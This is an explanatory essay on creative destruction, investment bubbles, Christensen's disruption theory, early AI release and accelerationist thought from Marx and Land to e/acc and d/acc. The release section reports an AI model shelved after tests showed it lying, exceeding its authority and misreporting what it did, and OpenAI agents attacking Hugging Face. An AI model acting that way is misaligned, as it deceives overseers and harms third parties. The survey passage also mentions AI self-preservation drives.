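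Caballero and Hammour reached the opposite conclusion from the liquidationists. Restructuring requires closing businesses and opening new ones, and a slump can bring forward the closures while delaying the openings for years. In *The Cost of Recessions Revisited*, they concluded that recessions reduce the amount of restructuring over the whole cycle. Their *Creative Destruction and Development* (2000) links this decline in restructuring to the tight credit that follows a crisis.

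Kozeniauskas, Moreira and Santos matched a survey of firms with administrative records and found that productive firms kept more of their staff during the Covid-19 recession, but that closures among weak firms did not rise. Governments were supporting businesses on a huge scale at the time, so a liquidationist could fairly argue that this support stopped the recession from closing weak firms.

### Bubbles that leave something behind

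In a newer argument, the benefits come from the spending before the crash. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez described five technological revolutions since the 1770s. In each, she argued, investors got carried away and paid for far more infrastructure than anyone yet needed. After a crash, the new technology spread through the rest of the economy using that infrastructure. Her argument is easy to misuse here, since the good years she described depend on governments rebuilding regulation and other institutions after the crash.

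Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber go further in *Boom* (2024), arguing that bubbles solve a coordination problem. Chipmakers don't want to build a faster chip until there is software that needs it, and developers don't want to write that software until there is a chip to run it. Excitement gets both groups to start at once. Hobart and Huber distinguish these bubbles from those, like American housing before 2008, in which people bet that the present would continue. Their examples of the good kind include the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, but it's hard to see why those count as bubbles, because governments funded them deliberately.

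Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, applied the idea to AI at a conference in Turin in October 2025. He called the investment boom an "industrial bubble" and said that such bubbles can even be good, because society keeps the inventions after investors lose their money. He cited the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, which bankrupted many companies but produced life-saving drugs. Bezos was making the by-product claim, since he would presumably prefer to have the drugs without the bankruptcies.

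Railways are the best case for this belief. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but in 1850 the country had around 6,000 miles of line, roughly three times as much as before the mania. Fibre-optic cable is the usual modern example. Telecom companies in the late 1990s laid far more than anyone could use, and several went bankrupt. One, Global Crossing, sold a controlling stake for 250 million dollars, a small fraction of what its network had cost. The cable stayed in the ground, and its capacity grew as engineers learned to send much more data down each strand.

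AI chips become outdated faster than cables do. If a crash and the bankruptcies after it left equipment idle for three years, a cable that lasts 25 years would have 88% of its life left, while a chip that lasts five years would have 40%. Nvidia, the main supplier, brings out a better generation about once a year. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in March 2025 that once the newest chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation. That year Amazon cut the working life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

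Huang was selling the new chips, though, and his joke is probably wrong. An older chip that draws 700 watts uses about 600 dollars of electricity a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If a new one costs 30,000 dollars, lasts five years, draws 1,000 watts and does three times the work, then matching the old chip's output with a third of a new one costs about 2,300 dollars a year, including electricity. So anyone who got the old chips for nothing in a bankruptcy sale would keep running them until they broke, unless they were short of power or space, which they might not be after a crash.

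The bubble argument still partly holds. An AI crash would leave several years of very cheap computing. It would also leave buildings, power connections and whatever people had learned about training models, which all last longer than chips. But by most estimates, chips and the equipment around them make up well over half the cost of an AI data centre, and they would be gone within a decade. Biotechnology, where the lasting product was knowledge, may be a closer precedent than the railways.

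### Who would pay for an AI crash

Bezos's investors can afford to lose money, but other people would lose money in a crash too. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, the former second-in-command of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in The Economist that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households about 20 trillion dollars and foreign investors another 15 trillion. Much of that would come out of pensions. Utilities that had built power lines for an abandoned data centre would try to recover the cost from their other customers.

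How far the damage spreads depends a lot on debt. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied bubbles in 17 countries since 1870 and found that recessions were deeper after bubbles fuelled by borrowing. When dot-com shares fell in 2000, shareholders bore most of the losses and the recession was mild. In 2008 the housing losses fell on banks, which then cut off borrowers who had nothing to do with housing.

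The AI boom at first resembled the dot-com case, because the largest technology companies were paying for data centres out of their profits. By late 2025 they were borrowing too. That October, Meta arranged about 27 billion dollars for a single site in Louisiana, mostly as debt, through a venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Bezos's contrast between industrial and financial bubbles becomes weaker as lenders finance more of the boom this way.

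## Disruption in startup culture

Technology founders generally expect to drive out their rivals themselves rather than wait for a slump to do it, and they call this disruption. The term comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, who meant something narrower than upheaval. In his theory, a disruptive product is cheaper than the one it displaces but starts out worse.

### Why good firms ignored small disk drives

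In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) asked why so many makers of computer disk drives had gone under. Seventeen companies made them in 1976, and by 1995 all but IBM's operation had failed or been acquired. He first guessed that the technology had moved too fast for them, but his data on every drive model sold between 1975 and 1994 showed otherwise. Established firms led every improvement that gave existing customers more of what they already wanted. For example, IBM and its rivals each spent over $100 million on one new kind of recording head.

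A series of smaller drives ruined the leaders, who could easily have built them. In 1981 the makers of minicomputers, which stood beside a desk, bought drives with 8-inch disks. Newer drives with 5.25-inch disks were bad by the minicomputer makers' standards.

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
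| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of one drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

The first desktop computers needed a small, light drive with a low total price. Newcomers such as Seagate sold their drives to the makers of these computers, while most established drive makers kept improving 8-inch drives for their best customers.

The small drives then caught up because their capacity grew by about 50% a year, while the capacity minicomputer buyers needed grew by only about 25%. At those rates, a drive that starts at 10 megabytes would meet the needs of buyers who need 40 megabytes at the start after about seven and a half years. Of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, only one became a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives.

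The established firms could have made both, and Seagate's case shows why they usually didn't. By 1985 Seagate had become the established firm, and its engineers had working 3.5-inch drives. They showed the drives to customers like IBM, who wanted 40 or 60 megabytes and had no use for a drive that held 20 and cost more per megabyte. Seagate's managers listened to their customers, as business schools teach, and cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals then sold 3.5-inch drives, mostly to Compaq for portable and compact computers, and took in 113 million dollars in its first year.

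Christensen was warning the managers of successful companies. His explanation of why they fail gives no reason to be glad about it.

### From a warning to a motto

The theory also gave founders a flattering way to interpret criticism. Experts' contempt for a product normally counts against it. But if winning products start out poor and established firms are bound to overlook them, a founder can treat that contempt as a good sign. A hospital or university that objects to a new product can seem to be making Seagate's mistake.

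Christensen and his associates helped spread the idea of disruption beyond business by proposing it as a way to think about poverty, illiteracy and health care. TechCrunch, a technology news site, has called its startup conference Disrupt since 2010. In 2011 Marc Andreessen, who later wrote an accelerationist manifesto, predicted epic battles between established companies and software startups, and added that Schumpeter would be proud.

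Venture capital, which buys shares in young companies, rewards this ambition. Suppose a fund puts 5 million dollars into each of 20 startups. If 19 fail completely and the other returns 60 times the investment, the fund has turned 100 million dollars into 300 million. The investors cannot lose more than they put in, so they prefer a company that might take over a market to one that will probably do fairly well. The fund's accounts do not include any harm the 19 failures did to other people.

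The startup motto "move fast and break things" came from Facebook. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, explained it to investors in 2012 by writing that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". In April 2014, when Facebook had more than a billion users, he replaced it with a promise to move fast with stable infrastructure, because engineers were losing more time fixing bugs than they gained by hurrying. Commentators revived the old motto in 2025 and applied it to the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's drive to cut the US federal government.

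Christensen, Raynor and McDonald complained in 2015 that people used the word "disruption" loosely, to support whatever they wished to do. By their definition, even the ride-hailing company Uber did not disrupt taxis, because ordinary taxi customers thought its service was better from the start.

### What founders say for themselves

Founders who defend disruption usually argue first that the people who can stop them have an interest in doing so. New York capped the number of its taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 a licence sold for more than a million dollars. The owners had a strong financial reason to fight Uber, and the regulator that had protected them for decades was not a neutral judge of what passengers wanted. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, bet that people who had tried the service would defend it against their city governments, and they often did.

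Adam Thierer generalized the point in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), which argues that people should be free to experiment unless someone can show that serious harm will follow. A two-year approval process inconveniences a company with a legal department, but it puts a startup with enough money for 18 months out of business. Hearings on a product that doesn't exist yet also tend to favor its opponents, because its competitors attend and its future customers don't.

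The other part of the case is that software mistakes are easy to undo. Jeff Bezos told Amazon's shareholders in 2016 that some decisions are irreversible "one-way doors" but most can be reversed, and that large companies waste time by treating them all as irreversible. A website can show a change to 1% of its users and withdraw it the same afternoon.

A made-up example shows how strong this argument can be. A new product is worth 1 million dollars a day to its users, so a month of extra testing costs them 30 million. The product has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that testing would find. If released with the flaw, it would do 5 million dollars of harm a day until the company withdrew it after three days. The expected loss from releasing it immediately is therefore 10% of 15 million, or 1.5 million, which is one-twentieth of the cost of testing.

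Withdrawing a product doesn't always undo the harm. Some New York taxi drivers had borrowed heavily to buy their licences, and they still owed the money after licence prices collapsed. In 2018 Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, but changing the platform could not undo that violence.

### Does the theory hold up?

In June 2014 the historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory in The New Yorker. According to Slate (2014), she found that his examples were weaker than he had claimed. Seagate, his main example of a disrupted company, was still a leading maker of disk drives, and many of the newcomers had failed. She blamed US Steel's troubles more on labour disputes than on the small, cheap mills that Christensen thought had undercut it. An investment fund based on the theory had closed quickly. He had also predicted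 that the iPhone would fail. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple and the crisis of disruption*, listed this as one of three wrong predictions Christensen had made about Apple.

Lepore also objected to the spread of the idea to schools, hospitals and newspapers. She argued that they have obligations to pupils, patients and readers that a maker of disk drives does not have, and that "people aren't disk drives". Slate's columnist suspected that she mainly wanted disruptors to leave her own industry alone. He also pointed out that picking counterexamples proves no more than picking examples.

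Christensen was furious about Lepore's article. In the interview reported in Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*, he called it "a criminal act of dishonesty" and said that his later work had answered every point. He replied that US Steel survives by making sheet steel for the top of the market, where his theory predicts that a company will retreat when cheap rivals take the bottom. That is a fair answer about steel, but it also lends some support to Lepore's complaint that the theory is circular. It is hard to say what would count against the theory if both a firm's collapse and its survival at the top of the market confirm it.

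In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples. They asked at least one expert on each case whether it met four conditions of the theory, and did not mention disruption until the end of the interview.

| Condition | Cases that met it |
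|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Established firms could have responded to the newcomer | 47 (61%) |
| Established firms floundered because of the newcomer | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

The 9% figure makes the theory look worse than it probably is, because the second condition alone ruled out 60 cases. That condition is strange in some industries. When asked whether surgery had gone beyond what patients needed, one expert wondered if that would mean "too little risk of death". The judgements were also opinions, often from one person. But the cases were the theory's own examples, chosen to make it look good, and in 38% of them the established firms did not flounder.

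King and Baatartogtokh offered other explanations for many of the cases. Some firms were already struggling with pension costs. In other markets, so many startups entered that a few were bound to do well whatever their strategy. They thought the theory was useful as a warning to complacent managers but poor at predicting what would happen. For a founder, this means that a bad product usually isn't a sign of coming disruption. Counting the firms that lost to competitors also doesn't show whether the public benefited.

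Christensen responded to earlier statistical tests of his theory by saying their measures were too blunt. He was more willing to blame the theory's users, saying in 2014 that people would twist the idea and "use it to justify whatever they wanted to do in the first place".

### Releasing AI early and learning from use

AI companies inherited the startup habit of releasing early, but OpenAI defended it on safety grounds. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, rather than a much stronger one all at once, would give people and governments time to adapt. Two months later the company added that laboratory testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its products. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

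Anthropic began more cautiously. In March 2023 it said that it had finished the first version of its model, Claude, a year earlier and had kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude once competitors' public models had nearly caught up.

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 was a good test of OpenAI's argument for early release. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. People noticed almost immediately, and the company began withdrawing it within days. But OpenAI would also have found the flaw before release if it had listened to its expert testers. It admitted that some of them had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because users in trials liked it.

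That month OpenAI also revised its safety rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a rule, when a company releases a system depends partly on what its least careful competitor does.

In September 2026 OpenAI was still moving quickly. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it said was its first model to reach the "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. Businesses got it first so that they could fix their weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But the announcement, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), promised the model to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Two more models followed that month, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed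 apps* (2026), and GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October.

OpenAI cancelled that release. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, and CNA ran Reuters' report as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. A fuller account in the Milwaukee Sun, under the same title, also quotes her as saying, "When we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar."

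This decision departed from the old habit, because a startup would normally fix these flaws after launch. It was also a sacrifice for a company in a race. But an assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so the decision does not show what OpenAI would do if safety and sales conflicted.

Holding back a release also can't protect people from harm that a model causes before release. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot reported that OpenAI responded by slowing its development. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

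The dispute about early release is largely about which AI mistakes people can undo. Defenders can point to the flattering update, which OpenAI removed from its own servers, while critics can point to stolen data or to models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, are public. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, people copied it around the internet within days, and Meta could not get it back. If the flaw in the made-up example did a billion dollars of permanent harm, the expected loss from immediate release would be 100 million dollars, far more than the 30 million spent on testing.

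Someone has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed. Users could see the flattery in ChatGPT's replies, but someone who leaves an agent to work alone for hours may see little except the agent's own report. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave inaccurate reports of what it had and had not done, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). In the made-up example, the company needed three days to notice the flaw and withdraw the product. If an agent's misleading reports stretched that to more than two months, testing would be cheaper, even though the company could still withdraw the product.

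## Accelerationism, from Nick Land to the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological or social change rather than slow or steer it. It is broader than the argument startup founders usually make for speed, which is about a particular product and the users waiting for it. Its supporters, who agree on very little else, have included communists, the philosopher Nick Land, who expected nothing human to survive the change, and the Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen.

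### Speeding up capitalism to get past it

In *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech in Brussels in January 1848, Marx argued that free trade would hurt workers. British manufacturers had campaigned against tariffs on imported grain by promising cheaper bread. Marx replied that the tariff cost a worker about 3 pence a week, while a handloom weaver's weekly wage had fallen from 28 shillings to 5 between 1815 and 1843. He said employers would use cheap bread as a reason to cut wages again. He still supported free trade, because it "hastens the social revolution".

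Marx wanted to speed up the conflict between workers and employers, and he was prepared to let workers' lives get worse to bring it to a head. His argument is a cleansing claim, and the historical evidence counts against it. Britain kept free trade until the early 1930s without a revolution, while the revolution of 1917 came in Russia, which had some of the highest tariffs in Europe.

The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari returned to the idea in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They asked whether revolutionaries in poor countries should withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised, or go further into it and "accelerate the process". By this they meant "deterritorialization", the way markets dissolve old ties. Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes it as change that feeds itself, unlike a thermostat, which corrects every drift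 in a room's temperature. If custom decides who farms each field in a village, little changes from one generation to the next. Once people can sell their land, some leave to work in factories, the factories make cheap goods, the goods ruin the village craftsmen, and they leave too. Deleuze and Guattari hoped that this might eventually carry people beyond capitalism, but they put it as a question and answered with a "perhaps".

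### Nick Land removes the benefit

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, predicted in *Meltdown* that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates *Meltdown* to 1994. In Land's story, markets and machines feed each other's growth until no government can contain them. He calls the attempt to contain them the "Human Security System", and he describes man as "drag".

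Land writes more plainly in his later introduction that capitalism grows in order to grow, that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master", and that creative destruction is "the whole of it". Schumpeter thought creative destruction raised output in the long run, which gave people a reason to put up with it. Land uses the phrase without promising any benefit, so nobody can test his view by checking whether the benefit arrives.

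He did publish a timetable, however. *Meltdown* contains a list of dates at which the process was supposed to speed up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so the dates close in on a final year:

$$1500 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + \dots = 1500 + 512 = 2012.$$

Humanity did not end in 2012, though an admirer of Land could point out that a neural network called AlexNet set off the present boom in AI that year. Land also guessed well about the technology, dismissing AI systems built from hand-written rules and expecting more from neural networks, whose behaviour he thought nobody would be able to predict. But much of *Meltdown* is closer to science fiction than to argument, and his good guess about neural networks is little evidence that people cannot control them.

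### The left-wing version

The British critic Benjamin Noys gave accelerationism its name around 2010, as a criticism. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), he complains that accelerationists merely replaced the left's fear of technology with a love of it, and so neglected the question of who controls it.

*A Marxist heresy?*, a review in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, points out that Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek took over the word "accelerationism". Their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* appeared in 2013. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) describes the movement as a response to the destructive crash of 2008, when people around the world condemned capitalism but no new system emerged.

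Williams and Srnicek wanted to speed up technological development and move beyond capitalism. They thought private companies wasted technology on slightly better gadgets when it could free people from work. In their 2015 book, *Inventing the Future*, they called for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income for everyone.

Land answered that they had drawn "a wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration, because anything able to keep acceleration going must be capital. That makes his claim true by definition. If a publicly owned laboratory invented a better battery and shared the design, Land would have to call the laboratory capital, and his claim would have no bearing on whether the left's programme could work. Noys reports that few people on the left still use the label "accelerationism". He now finds it mainly in the technology industry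 and among far-right attackers, who use it for the violence they hope will bring down the existing order.

### The premises of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an anonymous account called Beff Jezos announced it in a tweet that May. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a computer chip company, Extropic.

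In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon said that he and others, including another anonymous user called Bayeslord, used to talk online about the meaning of life, and that they started mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. "We bonded over that," he said. If his account is right, a shared dislike of AI safety drew the founders together before they had a theory to justify it.

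Verdon and Bayeslord set out the theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). It comes down to four premises:

1. Physics favours growth. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turn it into entropy. Life and intelligence came about this way.
2. Markets and AI continue the same process. Companies and states compete for resources as organisms do, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. Intelligence does not need a human body, or a living one.
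3. Control from above fails and does damage. Regulators use crude models of a system that is too chaotic to predict, and their rules suppress the variety that lets it adapt.
4. People should therefore help the process go faster, following the "will of the universe".

The physics comes from the theory of "dissipative adaptation", which the physicist Jeremy England developed, and from a theorem about heat. For a small system at temperature *T*, the theorem compares the probability of a change with the probability of its exact reverse:

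$$\frac{P(\text{change})}{P(\text{reverse})} = e^{Q/kT},$$

where *Q* is the heat that the change releases and *k* is a constant of nature. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This explains why some changes are hard to undo. But the formula fixes only the ratio. The change might have a 2% chance and its reverse one in a million, or both might be a billion times rarer. So the theorem does not show that matter will find its way to forms that capture more energy. England and his colleagues have simulated chemical systems that do drift that way, but it is a long step from those to a law about companies and civilizations.

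Verdon and Bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher to support the value of variety. Roughly, the more the members of a population differ in how fast they multiply, the faster the average rate rises. Suppose half an industry is made up of firms that grow 20% a year and the other half of firms that don't grow. The industry grows 10% in the first year. The fast firms then make up about 55% of it, so it grows 10.9% in the second. If all the firms had grown at the same rate, the industry's growth rate would not have changed.

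The example also shows the limits of the argument. The fast firms keep gaining until they are the whole industry, and then improvement stops because competition has used up the variety, even with no regulator involved. A government that broke up a dominant company or helped new ones to start would add variety, so by the founders' reasoning some rules should speed up improvement. The arithmetic also doesn't depend on how firms grow, so it would be the same if the fast ones grew by dumping waste in a river.

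Their case against control from above is stronger, since officials do know less than the people they regulate. But a rule doesn't have to rest on a model of the whole economy, just as a boiler inspector only needs to understand boilers. And if the system is too chaotic for anyone to foresee the effects of a rule, nobody can foresee the effects of leaving it alone either. Verdon and Bayeslord come close to admitting this when they describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

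Variety also helps a population only if its members can fail separately. If 100 laboratories each run an experiment with a 1% chance of destroying its own laboratory, about one will be lost and the rest can learn from it. If each experiment instead has a 1% chance of causing a disaster for everybody, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

### From what nature does to what people should do

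The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without adding a premise about what is good. A reader of the *Notes* raised the same objection by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things.

Another difficulty is that if the universe favours growth so strongly, it doesn't need helpers, and if growth depends on people choosing to help, they need a reason to do so. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* makes a related criticism of Land, that his vision looks bleak but is too optimistic, because he assumes that history has a goal that will justify it in the end.

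Verdon's defenders can supply the missing premise. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one defender's post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, so he can hardly be indifferent to an AI that killed everyone. Adding this value makes the argument much more respectable, but the argument then rests on that value rather than on the physics. Most people who worry about extinction hold the same value, but they dispute the forecast that going faster will lead to more conscious life.

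Verdon and Bayeslord address one version of the worry, a highly intelligent machine that feels nothing. They say nobody should fear such "zombie" systems because they would lose out to conscious ones, but they offer no evidence for this. A machine that felt nothing might work very well, and competition favors whatever works.

Verdon's defender on LessWrong thinks the real disagreement is about whether markets make AI safe by themselves. The idea has some merit, since OpenAI had both a commercial and a safety reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But Hugging Face was not the customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so no sale depended on protecting it.

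### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience on 16 October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which is about 5,000 words long. Many of its paragraphs begin "We believe", and it ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos, Bayeslord and Land, as well as Schumpeter and Christensen.

Andreessen describes the market as "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", much as Verdon and Bayeslord do. He cites William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The finding is good evidence against the view that inventors keep most of the gains. But it is an average for the American economy, based on productivity and profits, which leave out most uncompensated harm. If a company used a new technology to run scams, its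 victims' losses would not appear in the ratio.

Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and reverses its meaning. In Land's story the machine overcomes humanity, but Andreessen writes that it "works for us" and puts natural selection to work on ideas for people's benefit. He would like to see 50 billion people or more, whereas Verdon and Bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life. Andreessen argues that a competition nobody controls will still serve people because sellers have to please buyers. That holds for as long as people do the buying and the machines do as they are told. In the manifesto he simply asserts that "all the machines work for us", but in an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he gave a reason to expect machines to obey. He argued that AI is not alive and doesn't want anything, so the idea that it would decide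 to kill humanity is a category error.

Andreessen also writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". The 404 Media headline *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* applied this to regulation, but his word was "deceleration", which would also cover a company holding back a model for testing.

If an AI system would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year would lead to 10,000 deaths. But Andreessen counts only the deaths caused by delay. If a company released a medical system too early and it killed patients, those deaths were preventable too, and by his standard the release would also be murder. So we can't use his argument to decide how much testing is right until someone estimates both numbers. Mother Jones objected that many causes of early death, including much child and maternal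 mortality, already have remedies that governments don't pay for, and that legislators are unlikely to start paying because a machine recommends it.

The manifesto's most disputed section is "The Enemy", in which Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has lasted six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Some of these terms refer to ordinary work. Trust and safety teams remove fraud and images of child abuse from websites, and Andreessen's own firm warns investors, in a legal notice below the manifesto, that they could lose all their money.

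Andreessen calls the precautionary principle deeply immoral. In its strict form, the principle forbids any new technology until it is proved safe, and he is right that this would have stopped nearly everything. But governments at the 1992 Rio summit agreed on a milder version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

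Nuclear power is his best example. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, mainly by replacing coal, so many people probably died because more reactors weren't built. The example is awkward for e/acc, though, because if fear and regulation held back nuclear power for half a century, control from above is far from futile.

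In the manifesto, Andreessen says that people who believe AI poses an existential risk suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a bitterness that distorts a person's values. He doesn't argue that the risk is small. Someone who accepts his diagnosis has a reason to ignore a warning about AI without examining it.

### Replies, and a proposal to speed up defence

Many critics liked the manifesto's optimism but objected to its list of enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if he had stopped before the list. A Fortune reviewer (2023) found the essay largely concerned with bashing opponents. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus replied as a fellow optimist who had founded two AI companies. He argued that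 anyone who wants the good future has to work on the risks and should not treat the people who point them out as the enemy.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He agreed that delaying most technologies does more harm than good, but he thought AI was different because it could overtake humans and become the planet's dominant species. Andreessen, by contrast, had written, "We are the apex predator." Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that defend people ahead of those that help attackers. He called this approach d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic.

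Buterin's examples include vaccines, air filters that remove viruses from buildings, and software that programmers can prove correct. If every office filtered its air, a new virus would spread more slowly, whether it came from a laboratory or an animal. The government would also need less power to monitor laboratories and confine people to their homes. He shares the accelerationists' fear of central control, but thinks that good defences make a free society possible.

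But many technologies are useful for both attack and defence. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help a bank fix them or a thief exploit them, so much depends on who gets it first. OpenAI acted on something like Buterin's principle when it gave businesses a short head start with GPT-6 Astra.

Buterin, an avowed techno-optimist, went further in January 2025. He proposed making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that wasn't enough, building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies approved them every week.

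### Arguments since 2025

Andreessen's case for speed has leaned more on rivalry with China since 2025. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that January, he called it "AI's Sputnik moment". He had already warned in the manifesto that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. This argument might persuade even someone who thinks AI is dangerous. But it fits badly with his free-market philosophy, because the United States government responded to Sputnik by creating NASA and spending heavily on science and education. His firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a 2023 podcast about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

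Verdon has mostly argued through his company, Extropic. In October 2025 it presented chips that use the random jitter of electrons to do calculations. Its researchers estimated from simulations that the chips could generate simple images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy ordinary AI chips use. If this works on larger problems, it would advance the growth in energy and intelligence that e/acc calls for. It would also make Verdon rich, so he now has a commercial interest in acceleration, as Andreessen has had all along.

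Critics continue to attack the idea that acceleration is inevitable. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) argues that the slogan "accelerate or die" presents a false choice and puts human dignity second to a technological imperative.

Some of the sharpest disagreement has come from Land, the movement's patron saint. In October 2025 he told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that the acceleration "isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He thought people could only cooperate with it. Andreessen, by contrast, believes it "spirals continuously upward". Vincent Lê, in *The No-Human Future* (2026), says that technology optimists and the far right have both misunderstood accelerationism. This seems a fair reading of Land, but Andreessen could misread Land and still be right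 about AI.

### What separates the experts

Andreessen and Buterin disagree about whether AI is a tool that people will keep controlling, and AI researchers are split in much the same way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, about two-thirds of whom worked in universities. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

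| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The figures are average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Even industry researchers mostly thought that technical researchers should be concerned. People can take the risks seriously and still think that others exaggerate them. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

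Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Only 21% of respondents knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to seek things that help it reach that goal, such as self-preservation. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

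This evidence is weaker than it looks. The strongest correlation between familiarity and any of the main beliefs was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for at most about 9% of the variation in any of them. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about safety, so the worry may have come first. About 90% of the people Field emailed did not reply.

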